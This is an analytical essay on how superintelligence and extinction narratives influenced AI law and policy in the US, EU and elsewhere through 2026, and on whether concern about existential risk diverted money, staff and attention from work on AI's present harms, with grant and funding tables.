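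O'Sullivan cites the EU's AI Act as one of several signs that "the political energy clusters around future, speculative systems". Oldenburg and Papyshev cite it as a law that critical scholars informed and that focuses on present harms. A rough count of the Act's articles supports Oldenburg and Papyshev. The chapter on high-risk uses contains 44 of the 113 articles, while three (articles 51, 52 and 55) define systemic risk and set out the duties it brings, and a few more deal with enforcement. The timetable is a better argument for O'Sullivan's view. The duties for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the rules on high-risk uses, which were due in August 2026. However, the bans on present practices had already applied since February 2025.

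### Counting laws by subject

American states passed 131 laws on AI in 2024, up from 49 the year before, according to Stanford University's AI Index. Many of them were about deepfakes. That year Governor Gavin Newsom of California vetoed the best-known bill on catastrophic risk, SB 1047, which was aimed at models that might cause mass casualties or enormous financial damage. In 2025 California and New York did enact laws that require the largest developers to plan for catastrophic risks, but these two are a very small share of state laws on AI.

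This comparison gives little more than the scale, because a precise count by subject depends on how one classifies laws that cover several subjects. AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies, tags President Joe Biden's order on AI, the White House's *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), with nine risk factors and 22 governance strategies. An order like that belongs under both advanced AI and present uses.

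Texts can mean different things by "safety", so the word alone does not show which narrative a text reflects. Wang compares SB 1047 with the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, which the White House published in 2022. Both call for safe systems, but in the blueprint this means systems that have passed independent audits and do not discriminate. A model could satisfy either document and fail the other. Wang calls safety a "boundary object", an idea loose enough for different groups to work on together without agreeing on what it means.

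Counting laws also gives a law about election deepfakes the same weight as one that binds every leading AI company in California. The counts are good evidence that legislators mostly write laws about present uses, but they reveal little about which laws matter most.

### The American turn from safety to dominance

Biden signed his executive order on AI two days before the Bletchley summit. It covered civil rights, labour and competition as well as biological weapons. O'Sullivan argues that its strongest requirements applied to developers of future systems trained above a computing threshold, who had to share technical information with the government. Oldenburg and Papyshev similarly object that setting the threshold at 10²⁶ operations equates the size of a computation with danger.

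News reports describe several ways these narratives may have reached Biden's executive order on AI. *Politico* reported in December 2023 that the RAND Corporation, a think tank with large grants from Open Philanthropy, had played a key part in drafting the order. Jason Matheny, then RAND's head, had earlier described how effective altruists could "pick low-hanging fruit within government positions" (quoted by O'Sullivan). Fiction may also have contributed. Bruce Reed, Biden's deputy chief of staff, told the Associated Press that Biden had watched a *Mission: Impossible* film at Camp David about a rogue AI and found more to worry about. Reed also said that Biden was already concerned, so the film probably changed little.

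Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day back in office in January 2025, less than fifteen months after Biden signed it. Three days later he issued his own, which promised to "act decisively to retain global leadership in artificial intelligence" (quoted in Oldenburg and Papyshev). In Paris that February, Vance sought to move the conversation "from safety to opportunity", as Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, put it in *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit* (2026). The July 2025 AI Action Plan described winning the AI race as a national security and economic imperative, according to GovCIO Media's *White House Unveils AI Action Plan to Secure Global Dominance*. A December order, the White House's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), opens by linking American leadership in AI to "dominance across many domains"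 and accusing Biden of trying to "paralyze" the industry.

During these two years AI grew more capable and the story of an intelligence explosion became better known in Washington. Vance had read *AI 2027*, in which a race with China can end in human extinction. American policy became less cautious after an election, though it should have become more cautious if officials had heeded that scenario's warning. This suggests that who governs matters more to policy than how widely the story has spread.

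Some safety measures remained. In his June 2026 order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), Trump again rejected "overly burdensome regulation", but the order led to a voluntary framework for government review of the most advanced models. The framework is confidential, and in September ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) asked Trump to publish it. Until he does, outsiders cannot tell whether reviewers look for signs that AI is automating AI research or only for more familiar dangers such as hacking.

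### A Manhattan Project for AGI

The race with China may be a version of the same story with a different lesson, that the first country to build a superhuman machine wins everything. The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, came close to this view in its annual report of November 2024. Its top recommendation was that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI. The commission defined AGI as systems that "would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task", which is nearly Good's definition of an ultraintelligent machine.

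The recommendation's wording clearly matches the narrative, but it is unclear how the idea reached the commissioners. Five months earlier Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, had predicted a government AGI project in *Situational Awareness*, a long essay that many people in Washington read. The commissioners may have taken the idea from him, but by then they could have heard it from many people. Rivalry with China would explain a call for more chips and research. It doesn't so easily explain the choice of AGI as the goal, so the narrative probably influenced the recommendation.

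Congress did not create the programme in the year that followed. The nearest equivalent was an order Trump issued in November 2025, the White House's *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025). It opens by describing "a race for global technology dominance" in AI and compares the mission to the Manhattan Project. But its purpose is to speed up scientific research with AI, using the Energy Department's computers and federal data, rather than to build AGI.

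### Adopting a word without the belief

Trump's order of September 2026, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (White House, 2026), uses one of the narrative's central terms but adopts almost none of its content. According to Inside the Suits' *The government stops saying AI* (2026), the order requires the executive branch to use "Super Intelligence" and "SI" and not to "acknowledge the usage" of the old terms. But it defines Super Intelligence by pointing to the existing legal definition of artificial intelligence, which covers machine-based systems, such as spam filters, that make predictions, recommendations or decisions for goals that people set. Wiley Rein's *Executive Order Rebrands AI as "Super Intelligence"* (2026), a law firm's analysis, concludes that the order changes terminology but not the range of technologies that federal law covers.

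The motive seems to have been marketing. Lawler (2026), in *Trump and CEOs try to shed AI's toxic branding*, describes leaders in Washington and Silicon Valley who feared that a public backlash against AI and data centres would hold the industry back. Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, had begun to call data centres "super intelligence factories". Trump had asked his social media followers to vote on a new name, and in at least one poll they preferred "superior intelligence", as Walker (2026) reports in *Trump wants to rebrand AI as "super intelligence"*. Trump complained that "artificial" makes the technology sound fake. Walker notes that it was unclear whether he meant to refer to the established concept of a machine beyond human ability.

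If Trump had adopted the belief, he would have had reason to prepare for such a machine. Instead, in the speech announcing the new name, he promised to encourage the technology, "not rein it in". *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) reports that in December he said AI "might be too super" at times and called for some care, but those remarks fall well short of forecasting an intelligence explosion.

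The order has partly changed official language. Giella found that officials mostly complied, but both terms still appeared on major departments' websites. The State Department calls one project its flagship effort on Super Intelligence but uses "AI" four times further down the page. California's governor ordered state agencies to keep saying "artificial intelligence". Some AI companies told Lawler they would use "SI" when dealing with the government, while others doubted it would catch on elsewhere. In a YouGov poll that week, 53 per cent of respondents thought "artificial intelligence" the better term and 9 per cent preferred "super intelligence".

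Bernie Sanders, a senator from Vermont, has called on Congress to ban superintelligence in Bostrom's sense of the word, but federal agencies use it for everything from chatbots to weather models. Ted Lieu, a Democratic congressman, said Congress would reserve the term for models that come close to the "high bar" it used to imply. Trump gave Kratsios 60 days, until 28 November, to propose a legal definition. If Congress enacted one as broad as the order's, legislators who wanted to regulate machines beyond human ability would need another name for them.

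### What the Accord contains

On the day he signed the order, Trump also presided over the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed. In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) describes the accord as a single page that calls for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and independent oversight by company boards. The accord is voluntary, though Trump called it "morally binding", and it refers only vaguely to future laws.

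Apart from its title, little in the Accord depends on the singularity or an intelligence explosion. Banks and drug companies also have auditors and outside reviewers. Basu presents the Accord as Washington's response to a series of alarming safety failures at AI companies, which would have put pressure on any government, whatever its view of superintelligence. Warnings about superintelligence may still have made those failures seem more serious. Amodei, who has argued for slowing the most advanced AI, signed the Accord but called it only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks credited Trump's leadership for the companies' "accepting responsibility". Both men could support the Accord, and it does not commit anyone to either man's view of the future.

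Measures based on a belief in an intelligence explosion would be more specific, such as rules about AI systems that automate AI research inside a company, or a way to slow that research. Chan and colleagues proposed such measures the day before the signing.

### Competition and growth as rival explanations

Governments that show little interest in the singularity still support AI. Oldenburg and Papyshev describe China's policy as part of national development planning, Russia's as a search for independence from Western technology, and Brazil's as a plan for economic modernisation. None of these policies depends on a machine that improves itself. In September 2026 the G20, a group of major economies, issued *The AI Prosperity Compact*, which opens with productivity, competitiveness and scientific progress.

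The summits that began at Bletchley moved in the same direction. Britain hosted the AI Safety Summit, France the AI Action Summit in 2025, and India the AI Impact Summit in 2026. MeriTalk, a government technology news site, says the Bletchley Declaration focused heavily on safety, while the New Delhi text emphasizes "industry-led voluntary measures" and innovation and is closer to the Trump administration's position.

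Competition and growth therefore explain most of what governments have done to promote AI, and much of what they have declined to regulate. The narratives better explain a smaller set of measures: safety institutes, computing thresholds and official attention to loss of control. For these measures, it is also easiest to identify the people or texts that brought the narratives into policy.

The two explanations sometimes overlap. Wang points out that American export controls on advanced chips are mostly about competition with China, but also become a safety measure once people fear what China might build. Officials with different motives can then support the same policy. Wang worries that this hides a trade-off, since rising tension with China may increase the risk of catastrophe as much as the controls reduce it. Decisions where the motives conflict would help separate them, such as whether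 to sell chips to China for profit or whether to share safety research with it.

### Skewed priorities or unprepared governments

O'Sullivan thinks policy has gone wrong by taking speculation too seriously. He argues that debates about superintelligence turn questions about corporate accountability, lost jobs and biased software into abstract puzzles, and present the people building AI as humanity's guardians. Meanwhile, warehouse workers whose movements an algorithm dictates have to rely on outdated labour law. He grants that early work on superintelligence clarified real questions about control, but he objects to what companies and governments have done with it.

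The legal record only partly supports the claim that fear of extinction has crowded out other concerns. Sunak's summit and Biden's reporting duties gave future systems a prominent place, and the British institute dropped bias from its focus. But most of the AI Act and nearly all state laws concern present uses, and the Trump administration weakened rules on both present and future risks in the name of innovation. That administration calls extinction warnings a hoax, so if American workers lack protection from algorithmic managers in 2026, fear of extinction is unlikely to be the reason.

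The opposite complaint is that governments have barely begun to prepare. In the September paper that Olson reported on, scientists wanted governments to be able to see how far companies have automated AI research and to pause some of it. In one of their scenarios a year's worth of advances arrives within weeks, and they warn that once an explosion begins, "the window for action may close". On this view governments should prepare even though the danger is uncertain, because if they wait for certainty they could be too late. Oldenburg and Papyshev, who would rather base policy on observed harms, answer this objection by saying that most AI failures so far have been visible and correctable, as early nuclear accidents were, but they leave open whether the comparison holds.

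Most measures governments have adopted apply to models that companies release or sell. An intelligence explosion would start inside a company, with systems it had not yet released. A government could therefore have given superintelligence too much attention in its speeches, as O'Sullivan believes, and still have no plan for the event that Chan and colleagues describe.

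## Whether money, staff and attention were taken from present harms

In October 2023 Joy Buolamwini, who founded the Algorithmic Justice League to campaign against biased AI, objected that ranking hypothetical existential harms above existing ones "shifts the flow of valuable resources and legislative attention". In June Meredith Whittaker, a co-founder of the AI Now Institute, had complained that "a fantastical, adrenalizing ghost story" was hijacking attention from the problem that regulation needs to solve.

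The claim that growing concern about existential risk took resources from present harms is true if work on bias, labour, privacy or misinformation ended up with less money, staff or attention than it would have had without that concern. Suppose a group that campaigns against biased software has a budget of $1 million in 2022 and $1.2 million in 2024. If the budget would otherwise have reached $1.5 million, the group lost $300,000 to displacement even though its budget grew. If the budget instead fell to $800,000 because the group's main donor went bankrupt, concern about existential risk did not cause the loss.

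Growth in AI safety therefore doesn't show that AI ethics lost anything. The money may have come from outside AI. Coefficient Giving, the largest funder of AI safety, makes grants in about a dozen areas, including global health, so a dollar it moves into AI safety is more likely to have come from malaria prevention than from research on biased software. Someone who thinks the risk of extinction is negligible can still call that dollar wasted, but that doesn't mean it was taken from work on AI's present harms.

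### Five indicators from 2023

Late in 2023 an AI governance worker, writing for effective altruists, looked in five places for signs that attention to existential risk had reduced attention or resources for present harms, and concluded that it probably had not. The writer admitted to being closer to the safety camp than to its critics.

The evidence on policy was mixed. Biden's executive order addressed present harms, and Buolamwini herself called it "quite comprehensive". At the Bletchley summit, however, three of the four roundtables on risk covered subjects related to existential risk. Neither example shows what officials would have done without the concern about extinction.

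The most detailed evidence came from Google searches for 14 topics, including present harms, critics of AI and the organisations they work for. The analyst estimated how searches for each topic changed with searches about existential risk, holding general interest in AI constant. When searches about existential risk rose by one standard deviation, a typical swing, searches for the Algorithmic Justice League rose by 0.3 standard deviations, searches for the linguist Emily Bender, a critic of AI hype, rose by 0.4, and searches for copyright fell by 0.3. For ten other topics, the estimates were compatible with no effect.

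The analyst named copyright as the only possible exception among the present harms. But searches for "AI ethics" also fell, by 0.1, and the margin of error (−0.24 to −0.02) excludes zero. The effect is small, and people searched for AI ethics more after the surge of spring 2023 than before it. Still, "AI ethics" is the search term closest to what critics say has suffered. The model could also overstate the harm, because it is based on the assumption that talk of extinction does not raise general interest in AI. If the warnings made people curious about AI and they then read about bias, the model would not count that benefit.

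Critics of AI gained Twitter followers faster during and after the surge, with sudden jumps for Whittaker, Bender and Narayanan. Some of the new followers may have come for the debate about extinction, and a larger following does not fund staff. Major foundations were still making grants to AI ethics groups in August 2023, but foundations can take many months to decide, so those grants may reflect opinions formed before the surge.

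The fifth indicator was a comparison with environmentalism, where few people complain that climate change distracts from air pollution. The analyst doubted this argument too, since few environmentalists care only about present harms. Air pollution now causes a smaller share of deaths in richer countries than it did three decades ago, but that share might have fallen faster without competition from climate change.

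The analysis covers only about half a year after the surge and has no control group. A better study would compare countries where the extinction warnings received heavy coverage with similar countries where they did not.

### Grants since 2023

The table extends the record with later grants to two AI ethics groups, the Algorithmic Justice League and Gebru's institute, DAIR, from two foundations that have supported both. The figures for 2025 and 2026 come from the foundations' own records: Ford Foundation's *Core support for the Algorithmic Justice League* and *General Support*, and MacArthur Foundation's *Allied Media Projects* and *The Distributed Artificial Intelligence Research Institute*.

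| Funder and recipient | Last grant before 2023 | 2023 | 2025–26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ford to the League | $0.57m over 5 years | $1.33m over 3 years | $0.71m over 2 years |
| Ford to DAIR | $1.00m over 3 years | $1.10m over 2 years | $1.25m over 21 months |
| MacArthur to the League | – | $0.50m over 2 years | $0.25m over 6 months, then $0.50m over 2 years |
| MacArthur to DAIR | $1.00m over 2 years | – | $0.80m over 22 months |

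Both foundations kept funding these groups. Ford's general support for DAIR rose from about $330,000 a year to over $700,000, and Ford Foundation's *Core support for the Huniki Federation initiative* records another $1 million to DAIR for African language technology. MacArthur's support for DAIR fell slightly, from $500,000 a year to about $440,000. Ford's latest grant to the League is smaller per year than its 2023 grant, although the two probably overlapped for about a year.

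New money has also arrived. In November 2023 ten American philanthropies promised more than $200 million for work on present harms, without giving a timetable. Two years later ten foundations, including Ford and MacArthur, committed $500 million over five years to a programme called Humanity AI, according to MacArthur Foundation's *Humanity AI Commits $500 Million to Build a People-Centered Future for AI*. The foundations might have given some of this money anyway, since they will spend part of it through their existing programmes. Ford Foundation's *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants* lists $500,000 each for DAIR and the AI Now Institute. AI Now had received about $1 million from Ford six months earlier, according to Ford Foundation's *General support and project support for institutional strengthening*.

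These grants are evidence against the strongest version of the displacement claim, that donors abandon work on present harms to fund work on extinction risk. Funding for present harms might still have grown faster without the concern about extinction, especially since far more people now use AI and may be harmed by it.

### How the sums compare

Philanthropy for AI safety is much larger than philanthropy for present harms, and is growing faster. The first two rows below add up the estimates of each main funder's giving in Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), last updated in November. No comparable list exists for present harms, so the next two rows list only the largest commitments for which there are figures.

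| Spending | Amount | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| AI safety philanthropy, 2025 | About $570 million | Eight funders, with some double counting |
| AI safety philanthropy, expected in 2026 | About $1.85 billion | Thirteen funders, including some work on other catastrophic risks |
| Humanity AI | $100 million a year on average | Democracy, education, culture, labour and security |
| Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, 2025 | $75.8 million | AI for public purposes, not only the prevention of harm |
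| Capital spending by Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta, 2025 | Roughly $400 billion | All buildings and equipment, much of it for AI |

The 2026 total for safety funding is uncertain because more than half of it is $1 billion that Coefficient Giving has allocated to catastrophic risks of all kinds. Another $250 million is a guess at the OpenAI Foundation's grants, and the foundation had not published a list of its safety grants by November. European funding for present harms is smaller. The European AI & Society Fund's *18 funding partners pledge €10million to redirect AI* describes one of the main pooled funds.

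The categories also overlap. The OpenAI Foundation includes AI's effects on young people in its work on "AI resilience", so Manifund's total for safety may include some of that work. The European fund's grantees, who work on present harms, have won protections for children whom chatbots encouraged to hurt themselves. One evaluation can serve both fields, for example by testing whether a model gives dangerous advice to a depressed teenager and to a would-be poisoner.

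Little of the safety money seems to have come from donors who used to fund AI ethics. A July version of the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) observed that, apart from the OpenAI Foundation, the big funders had long been in the field, and that AI's growing prominence had not yet brought in much money from new donors. Both fields are also tiny compared with the industry they study. The four companies' capital spending in 2025 was about 700 times AI safety philanthropy.

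### Cuts that had other causes

Work on present harms has suffered losses, but the best-documented ones have other explanations. Several technology companies cut their ethics teams shortly before or just as the risk of human extinction from AI became a major news story. Bove (2023), in *Microsoft and Amazon have cut their AI ethics teams*, reported that Meta disbanded its Responsible Innovation team in September 2022, Twitter cut its ethical AI team that November, and Microsoft cut its ethics and society team during the layoffs of January 2023. Amazon laid off a similar unit at Twitch, its streaming service, in March.

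The companies were cutting costs and hurrying to release products. In a leaked recording, Microsoft executives told the ethics team that their superiors wanted OpenAI's technology in Microsoft's products as quickly as possible. Microsoft said that hundreds of its employees still worked on AI ethics, and Meta said that it had moved most of its team's members to product groups. The closest link to concern about existential risk is Musk, who has warned of it for years and owned Twitter when it cut its team, but he was dismissing thousands of employees of every kind at the time.

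Online platforms continued to cut the trust and safety teams that deal with abuse and misinformation. Platformer's *Is anyone left to defend trust and safety?* (2025) attributes the teams' decline to layoffs and political pressure.

Politics also explains the largest public cuts. Nextgov's *NSF cancels over 400 grants covering disinformation, deepfakes and STEM education* (2025) reports that in April 2025 the National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds much of American university research, cancelled over 400 grants worth about $328 million. The American Institute of Physics later counted more than 1,000 grants cancelled between 18 and 25 April. Much of this money was for science education, so the loss to research on AI was far smaller than the total. But the NSF's director also ended support for research meant to combat misinformation. The administration that made these cuts opposed diversity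 programmes and later dismissed extinction warnings as a hoax, so it had no wish to move the money to existential risk.

By 2026 the NSF was nevertheless funding university research on how to understand and control AI systems, in a joint programme with DARPA. A critic could say the agency had replaced one kind of research with another, though nothing shows that the money came from the cancelled grants. Britain's AI Security Institute is a more likely example of displacement, because it stopped working on bias while continuing to study extreme risks. An investigator would need its budgets and internal plans from before and after the change to establish this.

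### Time, lobbying and investment

Legislatures' time is more limited than philanthropic money, but the evidence that it was diverted from present harms is also weak. Narayanan, who once argued that existential risk was a distraction, said in 2025 that he had been wrong. He considered both the distraction of individuals, which Hoes and Gilardi had tested, and the distraction of coalitions that influence policy, and thought neither had happened. He also thought that since Biden's order, safety and ethics campaigners had often benefited from each other's work, though they were reluctant to cooperate. This is an informed judgement rather than a measurement, but it carries some weight because he was giving up his earlier position.

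The AI Now Institute thinks the focus on existential risk has narrowed the debate to whether to speed AI up or slow it down, leaving little room to discuss what AI should be for. This remains a conjecture, but researchers could test it by classifying the proposals discussed at legislative hearings before and after 2023.

Some also suspect that companies talk about distant risks to avoid binding duties in the present. A simpler explanation for their lobbying is that they dislike binding duties of any kind. OpenAI, Google and Meta all opposed California's SB 1047, which was about catastrophic risks. Companies can also argue that distant risks distract from present ones. In November 2023 Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, warned against letting "speculative, sometimes somewhat futuristic predictions" crowd out nearer problems, although Meta had disbanded its own Responsible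 Innovation team fourteen months earlier.

Promises of superintelligence may hurt work on present harms more by attracting investment in AI than by attracting donations. AI Now argues that the people most vocal about existential risk have done as much as anyone to speed up the industry. The loss of Microsoft's ethics team could be an example. If Yudkowsky's warnings helped to inspire OpenAI, as Altman has said, then fear of superintelligence helped to create the company whose products Microsoft was rushing to adopt. This argument is weakest in assuming that the race depended on OpenAI. Google already had LaMDA, so a similar race might have begun a little later anyway.

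### Where talented people go

By one rough count, about 400 people worked at AI safety organisations in 2022 and about 1,100 in 2025. The count includes 15 people each at AI Now and the Ada Lovelace Institute, which work largely on present harms, and it leaves out many academics. No equivalent count exists for AI ethics, but the two fields published similar numbers of papers at the conferences Roytburg and Miller studied.

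Few people at AI companies work on safety either. The columnist Parmy Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, estimated that those who do might fit on a single transatlantic flight. If present-harms work has lost talented people to another part of AI, they are more likely to have gone to the companies' much larger teams that build new models than to the safety teams.

Some people who would have studied bias have surely chosen existential risk instead. The training group BlueDot Impact offers up to $200,000 to people who switch to full-time work on AI safety or biosecurity. The maximum is 40 per cent of DAIR's grant from Humanity AI. But many AI safety fellowships accept fewer than 3 per cent of applicants, so most of the people they attract remain available for other work. Nobody has published data on where those applicants go, or on what they would have done without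 the fellowships. A survey of accepted and rejected applicants, repeated a few years later, could answer the first question and give some indication of the second.

Safety jobs may soon become much more attractive. The Next Web cites an estimate that the OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's founders and employees have about $370 billion for philanthropy. If they gave away a tenth of it each year, that would be $37 billion, about 65 times what the main AI safety funders gave in 2025. Even a small part of that could let safety organisations outbid AI ethics groups for the same researchers, even if no foundation cut a grant.
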